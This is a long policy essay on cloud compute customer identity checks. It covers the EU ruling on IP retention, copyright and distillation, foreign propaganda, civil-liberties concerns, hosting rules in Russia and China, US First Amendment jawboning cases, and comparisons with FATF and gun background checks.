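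La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and three other associations asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to strike down the 2010 decree behind this system. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, whose earlier rulings favored the associations. The EU court had let states make providers store everyone's internet addresses only for grave reasons such as national security or serious crime, because a list of addresses and times can reveal what a person reads and does online. Rojszczak (2024), in *Data retention in the light of copyright infringements*, notes that the earlier cases concerned those grave purposes, while this one concerned copyright.

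On 30 April 2024, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the court held that storing everyone's addresses is not necessarily a serious interference with fundamental rights. A state may therefore require it to fight minor offences too, on two conditions:

1. Providers must store the addresses and subscribers' names apart from their other data, with a "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life.
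2. The agency may learn a subscriber's name without asking a judge, and may link that name to pirated works twice. Before making a third link it needs permission from a court or an independent body, which cannot leave the decision entirely to software and should refuse if nothing suggests a serious offence.

The second condition exists because a list of the films someone downloads, unlike a name and address alone, may reveal their politics, religion or sexuality.

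eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment as a partial departure from the court's strict approach. The challengers were blunter. In La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), the group called it a "major U-turn" that allowed mass access to identities for "petty purposes". That is fair as a description of the purposes, since a limit that had applied to serious crime now gave way to a warning letter about a film. But the conditions had force. On 30 April 2026, exactly two years later, the Conseil d'État ruled that the French system met neither of them and told the government to change it, as the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy* explains. In the meantime Arcom can ask for names in minor cases only if the provider has kept the data separately. It may still send the first two warnings.

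The safeguards reached subscribers only after France had run the system under the 2010 decree for 16 years, and four associations had to litigate for much of that time to get the conditions applied. The Conseil d'État also made an exception for serious offences. If someone reports counterfeiting, the French offence that covers deliberate copyright infringement, Arcom can ask for the subscriber's name without checking how the provider stored the data.

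The judgment applies to telecoms companies under EU rules on private communications, and a court would not automatically extend it to a company renting out chips. But it suggests which parts of a compute customer's file a European court would protect. A name and a business address are the kind of data the judges treated most leniently. The operator of a pirate streaming service would probably fall under the exception for serious offences. The log of internet addresses and access times that Commerce wanted in 2024 is more sensitive, and a European state that required one would probably have to keep it separate.

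### Pirate hosts, AI developers and training data

Customer checks record who a customer is, which is what copyright owners want to know about the people who run pirate sites. But those sites need storage and bandwidth and hardly any AI chips, so a check that starts at a compute threshold would not cover them. Copyright owners could get these names only from a scheme with no compute threshold, like Commerce's 2024 proposal.

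Copyright owners might also use the checks to find out who trained a model, though this would be a minor use. They seldom need help with that, since the companies behind the best-known models advertise the fact and rightsholders have been suing them by name for years. A customer file would matter when somebody publishes a model under a pseudonym. Commerce's proposed reports on training runs would have recorded the customer, the dates and the amount of computing, so a rightsholder with access to them could have looked for a run that ended shortly before the model appeared. Any match would be a guess, and the reports would have covered only foreign customers training the most capable models.

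The question that matters most to authors and musicians is what went into the model, and neither a customer's identity nor its bill can answer it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (the learned numbers in a model) and each token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters, running 10,000 chips for 116 days. Anyone who knew these figures could work out that the model had been trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Processing a 100,000-word novel (about 133,000 tokens) once takes 8 × 10^17 operations, or 13 minutes on one of those chips. The bill would not show that those 13 minutes were spent on a novel, or whether the novel was licensed or pirated.

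To find the novel, the provider would have to open the customer's stored files and compare them with a catalogue of protected works. A match would not prove infringement, because the customer might have a licence or be relying on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The provider would also need to know about any licence or opt-out. EuroISPA told the Commission that infrastructure providers "typically lack visibility over training datasets", and its members' business depends on customers believing this.

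A legislature could avoid inspection by requiring customers to make a declaration, as in the invented law under which Calder would declare that it has licences for its recordings. The provider would have no way to check the declaration, so a careless firm could tick the box without doing the paperwork that a careful firm like Calder would spend money on. The declaration could still be useful later in court, since lying on it might be an offence, but a legislature could require it directly from the developer without involving the cloud company.

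Lawmakers have mostly sought information about training data from developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the United States, Senator Peter Welch introduced a bill in November 2024 that would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records, much as they can already subpoena a website for a user's name. EuroISPA mentions another idea in the European debate, a legal presumption that a developer used protected works unless it shows otherwise. It asked the Commission to apply any such presumption only to those with direct control over training, and not to infrastructure providers. Developers have also resisted, with Anthropic saying in the same review that transparency rules should respect the "highly confidential nature" of datasets. If developers win that argument, rightsholders may seek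 the information elsewhere, most obviously from cloud companies.

### Copying a model through its outputs

AI companies also complain about being copied. A competitor can send a model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

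Copyright law gives the companies little help, because American courts have held that a work needs a human author, so they rely mostly on their terms of service. They also defend their own use of other people's work as learning. Anthropic told the Commission that copyright "allows learning from works" to find facts and ideas that nobody owns, and a competitor could make the same argument about Claude's answers. The better objection to the three companies is that they opened accounts under false pretences, which an identity check could help prevent.

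The developer of the copied model is best placed to make the check, because it sees the questions and can notice when thousands of accounts ask similar ones. A company that rents chips to the copier sees only a small, ordinary training job. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, training a model of a trillion parameters on them once would take about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. A hundred Nvidia H100s could do it in about 11 days. This assumes that the copier already has a good model to improve, as these companies did.

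A hundred H100s are also far below the 758 that the November 2026 export rule allows a Chinese customer to rent in one data centre without a licence. That rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the harms it is meant to prevent, but it applies according to who owns the customer, so it treats Chinese companies the same whether or not they copy models. Large cloud companies, however, also sell access to other developers' models, where they can see the accounts and the questions. If the American government wanted identity checks against distillation, it could extend the due diligence that the rule already requires of data centres to this part of the cloud business, without giving the rule a new purpose.

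## Would the checks reach disinformation and political speech?

The US government's January 2024 proposal for customer checks already covered disinformation, whereas copyright owners have had to lobby for checks that would help them. Cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help hackers. BIS defined such a model by listing what it might help with, including finding software flaws, overloading websites and "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation".

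Disinformation doesn't fit well in that list. In the same proposal, BIS defined malicious cyber activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Someone who posts a false story under an invented name does not do this. The proposal also didn't define disinformation or misinformation. Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread to deceive, but misinformation includes mistakes that people pass on in good faith.

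The words about disinformation would have had little practical effect. The standard report on a training run covered the customer's identity and the run's size, dates and security, but not what the model would write or what the customer published. Commerce would have used technical conditions, such as the compute used in training, to decide which models were reportable. Almost any general language model can write propaganda, so the words about disinformation would have excluded few models. The Secretary of Commerce's power to bar customers depended on the definition of malicious cyber activity, which does not include propaganda. A foreign propagandist who trained a large model might therefore have appeared in a report, but the propaganda would not have given the Secretary grounds to close the account.

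In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked the agency to explain more clearly what the "AI monitoring" was for, and advised it to go ahead with only customer identification for the time being. That would have removed the reference to disinformation, which appears only in the part about AI models.

### What civil liberties and consumer groups feared

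The Global Network Initiative, whose members are technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, works on privacy and free expression. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the group predicted that cloud companies holding large stores of customer data would receive government orders to hand it over, and that hackers would try to steal it. It asked Commerce to avoid harming "civil society organizations and marginalized individuals around the world".

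The group had in mind customers like Linden Post, an invented news site run by four Belarusian journalists in exile in Vilnius. They publish from one American server and rent one AI chip to translate their articles. Under the 2024 proposal, they would have had to give their American host their names, addresses and payment details, and the host would have logged the internet address and time of each administrative login. Even if the US government had no objection to the site, anyone who broke into the host's records would learn where the journalists live and when they work.

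The Consumer Choice Center, an American consumer group, worried about the rule's effect on Americans, whom providers would also have had to question. The full title of its letter, *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), mentions a threat to "Online Free Speech", but the letter's arguments are about privacy, data breaches and police powers. The group noted that the rule would cover people who rent a server to store private documents, run a virtual private network or try out an AI model.

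The Consumer Choice Center's most useful point for political speech was its fear that the exemption from the identity checks would lead companies to hand over more about their customers than the law required. When a provider applied for an exemption, Commerce would consider whether it voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information about malicious cyber activity. BIS said that any cooperation had to be consistent with other law. But Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time, so a company that had one would have a reason to agree to officials' requests.

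The proposal covered any service on which customers can run "software that is not predefined", which some commenters thought included ordinary web hosting. In the most direct warning about speech, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that on this reading, everyone who wanted to start a blog would first have to pass a customer check. It told Commerce not to make people get "a license to use the Internet". Nothing suggests that Commerce wanted to check bloggers, and all these warnings concern a rule that never took effect.

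### The security case for checks on propagandists

Some foreign propaganda is a covert state operation, and its organisers have used American servers to hide. In February 2018 the US Justice Department charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies over a campaign to influence American politics, including the 2016 presidential election. According to the indictment, they bought space on servers in the United States and set up virtual private networks there, so that their social media accounts seemed to belong to Americans. In July 2024 the department seized two internet domain names and searched 968 social media accounts that it linked to a Russian network of fake personas run with AI software. It argued that Russia's security service had broken the emergency-powers law by using American domain names, so it did not need to prove that any post was false.

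The best argument for customer checks on disinformation and political speech is that an official can ask who is renting a server without judging whether what the customer publishes is true. A government that believes voters should know when a foreign intelligence service is talking to them could reasonably prefer identity checks to rules about content.

But the 2018 indictment also alleges that the Russians used stolen American identities to open payment accounts. People who could do that could probably have passed a web host's check too. Foreign dissidents such as the journalists at Linden Post would find it harder to get around a check, and they have more to lose if they give their real names.

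A compute threshold would not help to find propagandists, because propaganda takes very little computing. To write text, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, and a 200-word post is about 270 tokens long:

1.4 × 10^11 × 270 ≈ 3.8 × 10^13 operations per post

Generating a million different posts would take 3.8 × 10^19 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip could perform them in about 11 hours at full speed, or in four or five days at a more realistic tenth of that speed. Checks meant to catch propagandists would therefore have to cover customers using a single chip, such as Linden Post.

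### How a rule against foreign propaganda could reach domestic politics

A government could get from foreign propaganda to domestic political speech by several routes, and some are much better documented than others.

The easiest way to extend the checks would be to change the definitions. In the 2024 proposal, Commerce planned to decide which models counted through interpretive rules, which American agencies can issue without asking for public comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this was unlawful because the decisions would bind companies. An administration worried about election lies could have used the procedure to add smaller models that are good at imitating voices or writing persuasive messages, though nobody is known to have planned this.

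What counts as a threat to public debate also depends on who is in office. In January 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department listed disinformation as a danger. By 2026, under President Trump, the State Department had an immigration policy that affected people who study or moderate online content, which a federal judge temporarily blocked in July. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, the judge found that a coalition of researchers would probably show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes the people targeted as "tech researchers and online safety workers". Officials could use a customer file marked for links to disinformation against propagandists or against the researchers who track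 them.

The security argument for checking foreign customers also supports checking Americans, because a host that verifies only foreigners would miss hackers and Russian operatives who pose as Americans. India already verifies its own citizens, and researchers have proposed checking American customers who train the largest models. The US government has not proposed verifying every American who rents a server. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require that, because the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal covers only transactions in which a foreigner has an interest.

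Checks on Chinese companies have already begun to cover running models as well as training them. The November 2026 export rule counts the chips these companies can use for either purpose, and it mentions "weaponized disinformation" among the harms. But it does not require anyone to read what the models write. Enforcing a rule against propaganda would eventually require that, because a customer's bill is the same whether a server writes campaign leaflets or fake news articles. AI developers are better placed to read outputs than companies that rent out chips. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations whose accounts it closed. Governments could order cloud companies to do the same, but none of the American rules and bills on compute customers proposes this.

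Informal pressure on providers requires no new rule, and it has happened. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing leaked American diplomatic cables, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked the company about it. Amazon said it acted because WikiLeaks broke its terms of service, not because of the inquiry. Part of the problem with informal pressure is that nobody outside the company can be sure whether the inquiry influenced the decision.

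Amazon knew who WikiLeaks was without an identity check. Checks would matter more for obscure customers, because an official could use them to learn who was behind a small site and then call its host. A host that earns $50 a month from Linden Post has little reason to argue with the official, just as banks have little reason to keep customers who might get them into trouble with a regulator.

### Identity checks on web hosting in Russia and China

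Russia already requires web hosts to identify their customers. *Identification of hosting owners*, a customer help page from the Russian hosting company Rucenter, explains that since 1 December 2023 hosts may serve only people who have completed identification. Customers can do this by paying with a bank card held by the person named in the contract. IntelliNews' *Russia cracks down on foreign hosting providers* reports that hosts can also identify clients by phone number or documents. In January 2024, Commerce proposed requiring more than this from foreign customers.

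Hosts must also register. Under a law described in Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 406-FZ*, they must notify Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, before they begin work. Since 1 February 2024, only companies on the regulator's register may offer hosting in Russia.

Rucenter tells its customers that identification is meant "to improve Internet security". But Gorodissky, a Russian law firm that advises businesses, says in *Russia Introduced New Requirements for Hosting Providers* (2024) that the amendments aim to strengthen state supervision of hosting. The text of the law supports Gorodissky's account. According to TorrentFreak's *Putin Outlaws Anonymity*, investigators and security agencies may require a host to let them use its "computing power", and the host must keep this secret. A host also appears to take on considerable liability for what its customers publish.

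Russia applied such rules to messaging services before it applied them to web hosting. The European Audiovisual Observatory records a statute, in force from January 2018, that made messaging services verify their users' identities and carry out Roskomnadzor's blocking demands within 24 hours. But lawmakers also dropped some rules at the time, including special duties they had placed in 2014 on bloggers with more than 3,000 visitors a day.

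In December 2024, Roskomnadzor said it might restrict Amazon Web Services, GoDaddy, Hetzner Online and several other foreign hosts that had not complied with the hosting law (Interfax, *Russia might restrict operations of Amazon cloud platform, other web hosting providers*, 2024). IntelliNews adds that Roskomnadzor could instead stop Russian customers from paying foreign hosts.

Police prosecute people for what they publish, but it is less clear whether they have used hosts' customer files to do so. *Internet censorship and freedom of religion or belief*, an account of website blocking in Russia, explains that quoting the blocked site of an "undesirable organisation" can lead to prosecution for taking part in its activities. Linking to the site of a group that the authorities call extremist can also lead to a criminal case. A register of who runs each website would help with such cases, but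 the available evidence does not show how often it has.

China has required identification for longer. A 2005 regulation requires anyone who runs a website from a server in mainland China to register it with the government, usually through the host, and bars hosts from carrying unregistered sites. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, goes further. It requires companies that provide internet access, domain names, messaging or a place to publish to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to anyone who will not give them. Its stated aims include network security, national security and the public interest. The same law forbids people to use the internet to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order.

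In China, a company's customer records helped convict a political writer. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the Communist Party's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary supplied account information that linked the message to a computer at Shi's newspaper, and the court cited it as evidence. Shi was sentenced to ten years in 2005. The case predates the 2017 law, and an internet address and a time were enough to make the link without a verified identity. In 2024 Commerce wanted cloud companies to log the same two details. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, partly in response to the criticism that followed the case.

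Chinese police also use the rules on false information against people who are telling the truth. In January 2020 they reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for warning colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. They withdrew the reprimand after Li died of the disease.

The record in Russia and China shows that a check with an ordinary security purpose, and no more questions than the American one, can help a state identify who is publishing. It does not prove that customer checks lead to censorship, because both countries already policed speech when they introduced them. Whether American checks would be used this way depends mainly on American courts.

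### What American law would prevent

American law strongly protects political speech, even when it is false or anonymous. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2012 it refused to treat lies as a category of unprotected speech. Congress could not simply ban a model from writing misinformation, and a law that made Americans identify themselves before publishing a website would face a serious challenge. The government would reply that a customer check reveals a person's identity only to the host, not to the public. The courts have not settled whether that difference is enough.

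The main ruling on informal pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, who supervised banks and insurers in New York. Vullo had been investigating an NRA insurance programme that broke state law. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London after a school shooting in February 2018 and offered to have her department overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. Vullo then sent letters encouraging New York's banks and insurers to review the "reputational risks" of doing business with the NRA.

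The case had not gone to trial, so the justices had to take the NRA's account as true. On that basis they ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not coerce them into doing so in order to punish or suppress its speech. Judges tell persuasion from coercion by considering factors such as the official's authority over the company, what the official said, and how the company reacted. The NRA's claim was valid even though the insurance was illegal and selling insurance is not a form of expression.

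A regulator of cloud companies could easily be in the same position as Vullo. Suppose an official who enforces customer checks finds gaps in a host's records and offers to ignore them if the host drops a campaign group. After *Vullo*, the group should have a good case. If the official only says in public that the group is a disgrace and that decent companies should avoid it, the group probably has no case.

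The NRA established this principle but did not get damages. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. The judges thought it had not been clear in 2018 that pressure on other companies' "nonexpressive conduct" could violate the First Amendment. On 23 February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who did the same today would have a weaker claim to immunity because of the 2024 decision, but one who used a slightly new method of pressure might still avoid damages.

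A customer who loses a host also has to prove that government pressure was the reason. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court threw out a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the harm they alleged. A cloud customer would often have a harder time proving this, since hosts can cite their terms of service when they close an account and officials can make their requests by telephone.

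Plaintiffs do better when officials publicly take credit for pressuring platforms. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) describes an April ruling against Pam Bondi, who as attorney general had demanded that platforms remove speech and then talked about it on Fox News. In November the government accepted a permanent court order protecting Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of immigration raids, and a Facebook group that reports sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the case, gives its account in *VICTORY*. It sued in February, so its clients needed nine months and experienced lawyers to get the order.

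Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026 to give people better remedies against this kind of pressure. In the Techdirt post *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, Masnick (2026) says the existing remedies are limited and calls the bill "not bad", but calls some of the premises behind it silly.

### The gap for foreign customers

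These protections are much weaker for the people American compute checks mostly cover. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under the US Constitution. If an American official pressed Linden Post's host to drop it, the four journalists in Vilnius could not rely on the First Amendment as the NRA did. The site's American readers might have a claim, because the Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political publications. The host could sue to defend its own rights, but it is unlikely to if it has just given in to an official.

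Foreign publishers get more help from the emergency-powers law. The law bars the president from using it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the movement of "information or informational materials" across borders, whoever wrote them. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that Commerce's identity checks would break the same rule by making it more expensive to provide foreigners with services that carry information. No court has ruled on that argument. The government could answer that it was regulating the rental of computers and not what people published with them, as it did with the domain names it seized in 2024.

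The exemption limits only the emergency-powers law. The November 2026 rule rests on export-control law, so a foreign publisher could not use the exemption to challenge it. For now that matters little to Linden Post, since the rule is meant to identify large customers with owners from China or other embargoed countries. It would matter if the government used export-control law to extend customer checks to smaller foreign customers, because Linden Post would then depend mostly on its host's willingness to go to court.

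## Is finance a fair guide to what would happen with compute?

The history of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a good guide to how customer checks on compute could gain new purposes, but a poor guide to how likely that is. Compute checks share the features that made new purposes easy to add in banking. But few customers rent large amounts of compute, and investigators can learn much less from compute rental records than from bank records. Identity checks also don't always gain new purposes. American gun dealers have checked their customers through an FBI system since 1998, and the system is still used for little except keeping guns from people who are barred from owning them.

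### What compute checks share with bank checks

In both cases, governments make private companies do the checking and bear most of the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial companies spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. The president's budget for 2024 gave $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury branch that receives the banks' reports. That is about $178 of company spending for each dollar of the agency's budget, though other agencies also police the banks. Requiring data centres to ask customers one more question would cost a government just as little.

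Compute checks would also build on much of the work already done for bank checks. Egan and Heim point out that companies already have the ownership documents their banks ask for, and that cloud providers could draw on the financial sector's compliance expertise. They also suggest reporting customers from countries on FATF's high-risk list, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. If a government adopted that suggestion and FATF then listed another country for failing to stop terrorist financing, that country's AI developers would come under suspicion too.

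Officials value customer records in both finance and compute. When the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for compute in 2024, one reason it gave was that they would help with law enforcement requests. A crisis could also bring new demands quickly, as the attacks of September 2001 did in banking, but the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 have not done so yet.

### Where compute differs

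Banks handle the payments that almost any profitable crime leaves behind, so FATF could add one crime after another while bank staff kept looking for the same signs. Cloud providers have no such general signal. Their bills record how many chips a customer used and for how long, from which an investigator can learn almost nothing about fraud, copyright infringement or propaganda. This difference probably does more than any other to slow the addition of new purposes, though not those that depend only on who the customer is, such as sanctions or export control.

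Nearly every adult in a rich country has a bank account, while few organisations rent the 759 Nvidia H100 chips needed to cross the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. Records on so few customers would be of little use to a tax office or a fraud squad, which slows the spread of checks to other purposes as long as the threshold stays high. A scheme without a threshold, such as India's, lacks this protection. Egan and Heim supported a high threshold because they thought monitoring the compute behind every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful, though they accepted that some smaller models already raised worries about chemical and biological weapons.

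The US government has so far aimed its compute checks at foreigners, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act covered Americans from the start. The focus on foreigners slows any spread to domestic matters such as American election leaflets, because the files would mostly describe people abroad. But it makes it easier to add purposes that affect only foreigners, such as the invented Dublin dictation firm Calder Speech, because they have no vote in American elections, nobody in Congress to complain to and little protection from the US Constitution.

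The cloud industry is concentrated and politically strong. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after industry and allied governments protested. Big banks had political influence too, but FATF still took on new purposes. The cloud industry's influence will probably slow expensive checks on every customer more than extra questions for a few foreign ones, since it didn't stop the 2026 rule from taking effect. Concentration also helps checks spread in one way, because a government can reach most of the market by talking to a handful of companies.

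No international body yet sets standards for compute checks or reviews how governments apply them. That slows the spread of new purposes between countries, since nobody can put a government on a list for ignoring the checks, as FATF can in finance. But FATF's members had to agree before they added a purpose, whereas the United States can add one to its compute rules on its own, and it can reach data centres abroad because they use American chips. Egan and Heim thought consistent standards would keep American providers from losing business, which gives supporters of the checks a reason to build an international body.

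Thresholds go out of date in both fields, but much faster in compute. American banks must report cash dealings above $10,000, a figure that dates from 1972. Over the next 50 years US prices rose about sevenfold, so the rule came to cover sums that would once have been far too small. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the compute used to train models was doubling every six to 12 months. A sevenfold increase takes

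log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings

or roughly 17 to 34 months. At that pace, a fixed compute threshold would lose as much ground in three years as the cash threshold lost in fifty. This speeds up growth in the number of customers who must comply, though it adds no purposes. Egan and Heim's answer was regular review of the threshold, but reviews also give other agencies a regular occasion to ask for something more.

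### Was FATF picked because it grew?

A sceptic could object that people who worry about creep cite FATF because its purposes grew. Egan and Heim instead chose banking because they wanted to learn from the most mature use of customer checks. But FATF would hardly be a model for anybody if it had stayed small or closed after its first report. According to Keatinge, people at the 1989 meeting wondered whether it would last three months.

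The scholarship has the same bias. Bert-Jaap Koops observes in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the term to criticise developments in technology and data governance. Critics have little reason to write about systems that kept only their original function.

A little arithmetic shows why the way a case is chosen matters. Suppose an analyst has no idea what share of identity-check systems gain new purposes, and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, says that after seeing *k* systems gain purposes out of *n* drawn at random, the analyst should put the chance that the next one will do so at

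(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no past cases to go on, the chance that checks on compute would spread to new purposes is 1/2. If one case is drawn at random and its checks turn out to have spread, the chance rises to 2/3. If the analyst went looking for a case where checks had spread, the chance stays at 1/2, because the search would have succeeded whatever the true share of such cases. Ten random cases, eight of which had spread, would justify 75%, but nobody seems to have compiled such a sample.

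FATF is still useful evidence that purposes can grow, and it shows how they did. An analyst can check whether the same conditions hold for compute. For example, banks have a general signal that cloud providers lack. Koops's article helps with this comparison by connecting function creep to related ideas, including the ratchet effect, in which a change is easier to make than to undo, and policy spillover, in which a measure in one field makes a similar measure easier in another. FATF looks like a ratchet, since it has added purposes and dropped none. American compute checks don't so far, because they lost their safety purpose when Trump revoked Biden's order.

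Koops's definition describes a kind of change but not how often it happens. The AI Now Institute essay treats creep as normal and cites the legal scholar Paul Bernal's view that the risk exists whenever data is held. If Bernal is right, the systems most likely to stay narrow are those in which the government keeps hardly any data.

### A system that stayed fairly narrow: American gun checks

The Brady Act of 1993 requires licensed gun dealers to request a background check before selling to an unlicensed customer. The FBI's system checks the buyer against records of people barred from owning guns, and the dealer often gets an answer within minutes. The government could easily have used the system to build a list of gun owners, which police would have found valuable.

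Four federal provisions forbid a federal gun registry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024). Two mainly restrict the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which regulates gun dealers, and two restrict the FBI. The oldest dates from the late 1970s, when the Carter administration wanted dealers to submit quarterly sales reports and Congress refused to fund the plan. The Brady Act bars every federal agency from using the background check system to register guns, gun owners or sales, except for people prohibited from owning guns.

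The Brady Act also told the FBI to destroy its records of approved buyers, apart from an identification number and a date. The FBI at first kept the records for a limited time in an "audit log" to test whether the system worked. Many commenters called that a registry, and the FBI answered in the Federal Register (1998) that it "will not establish a federal firearms registry". Since 2004, Congress has required the FBI to destroy identifying information within 24 hours of telling a dealer that a sale may go ahead, and in November 2011 it made that rule permanent. The FBI moved its audits to soon after each sale, as it explained in the Federal Register (2004).

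The attacks of September 2001 tested these limits in the same weeks that FATF took on terrorist financing. The FBI wanted to know whether people it had detained had bought guns. In *Checking Names of Prohibited Persons Against Records in the NICS Audit Log* (1 October 2001), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel allowed the FBI to search the log for noncitizens whom the law already barred from owning guns. The office acknowledged that "the more immediate purpose" was the terrorism investigation, but thought this acceptable as long as the search was also a genuine audit. The FBI could not search for mere suspects or use the log for general law enforcement.

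Attorney General John Ashcroft refused to go even that far. After the FBI found that two detainees had been approved to buy guns, the Justice Department stopped the search and turned down the FBI's appeal, according to the Associated Press (2001). The Los Angeles Times' *Ashcroft Tightens Gun Checks but Limits Use of Data* reports that Ashcroft, a strong supporter of gun rights, said the law allowed use of the records only for audits. The Violence Policy Center (2002), which campaigns for gun control, accused Ashcroft of misleading Congress once the October opinion became public. The accusation has some force, because the department's own lawyers had read the law less strictly. Their reading also means that the wording of the law alone did not keep the system narrow, since an attorney general with other views could have used the opinion.

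The limits did weaken a little. Another Congressional Research Service report notes that, from February 2004, the FBI reportedly temporarily kept the records of approved buyers who matched the terrorist watch list and passed them to its investigators. Senator Rand Paul (2025) asked ATF about documents it had released by mistake, which suggested that its agents could ask the FBI for alerts about a named person's gun checks for 30 to 180 days. An immediate alert might not break the 24-hour rule, but it would turn a check on whether someone may buy a gun into a way of watching that person.

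Attempts to make more gun sellers run background checks have mostly failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* describes a bill that would have required checks on nearly all private sales within a state. The House of Representatives passed it in 2019, but it never became law. A later ATF rule would have treated more sellers as dealers. *Federal Court Strikes Down Biden ATF Engaged in the Business Rule* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the rule in June after four states and several gun groups challenged it.

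### The dispute over closed dealers' records

Dealers keep their own files on each sale, and the 24-hour rule does not apply to those files. When police recover a gun in a criminal investigation, ATF traces it from the manufacturer to the dealer, who looks up the first buyer. A dealer who closes must send the files to ATF within 30 days. ATF scans them, and its staff can search the images by serial number but not by the buyer's name. ATF held about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, according to its proposal in the Federal Register (2026).

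Gun groups think this is the registry that Congress forbade. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls dealers' old records a "semi-decentralized registry". In GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), Congress's auditors found that the scanned images complied with the ban on centralising dealers' records, but that two of the four ATF systems they examined had not always done so. In one, ATF had kept some closed dealers' data on a single server of its own, which it wiped in March 2016. Another system obeyed the ban but held more than 10,000 buyers' names for longer than the two years ATF's policy allowed.

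Dealers originally had to keep the records for as long as they stayed in business. The requirement became 20 years in 1985 and went back to the original in 2022. In May 2026 ATF proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, partly because of public concern about a registry. The limit would also apply to ATF's own images. There is no sign of a final rule yet.

Supporters of gun control say the limit would do too much harm. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons 2026), published by the gun-control group Everytown, estimates that it could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. That fits ATF's figures for 2024, when 49,920 of its 464,325 successful traces relied on records more than 20 years old. But nearly all of those records came from closed dealers, and ATF would count the 20 or 30 years from the day it received them. A record of a 1995 sale that arrived in 2015 would be kept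 until at least 2035, so the limit would probably hinder fewer traces at first.

Gun checks show that a useful identity check can last for decades, through a major crisis, without becoming a general police tool. Three conditions helped. The FBI keeps almost no records on approved buyers, organised gun owners fight every extension in Congress and the courts, and the constitutional right to own guns strengthens their case. But choosing gun checks because they stayed narrow is the same selection error as choosing FATF because it expanded, so the two cases do not average out to even odds.

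Compute customers have less of each of these advantages. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep customer files for at least two years. The largest cloud companies have plenty of influence, but they are more likely to use it to resist costs than to protect a customer like Calder. But a list of gun owners would be far more useful to the police than a list of companies that rent chips, so officials have less reason to press for the compute files.

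### What would change the estimate for compute?

| What happens | Effect on the estimate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agency with no part in export control gets customer files without an open decision to allow it | Raises it most | This is function creep in the use of the records |
| Commerce finishes the 2021 hacking rule without a compute threshold | Raises it | Far more people would be on file, as in banking |
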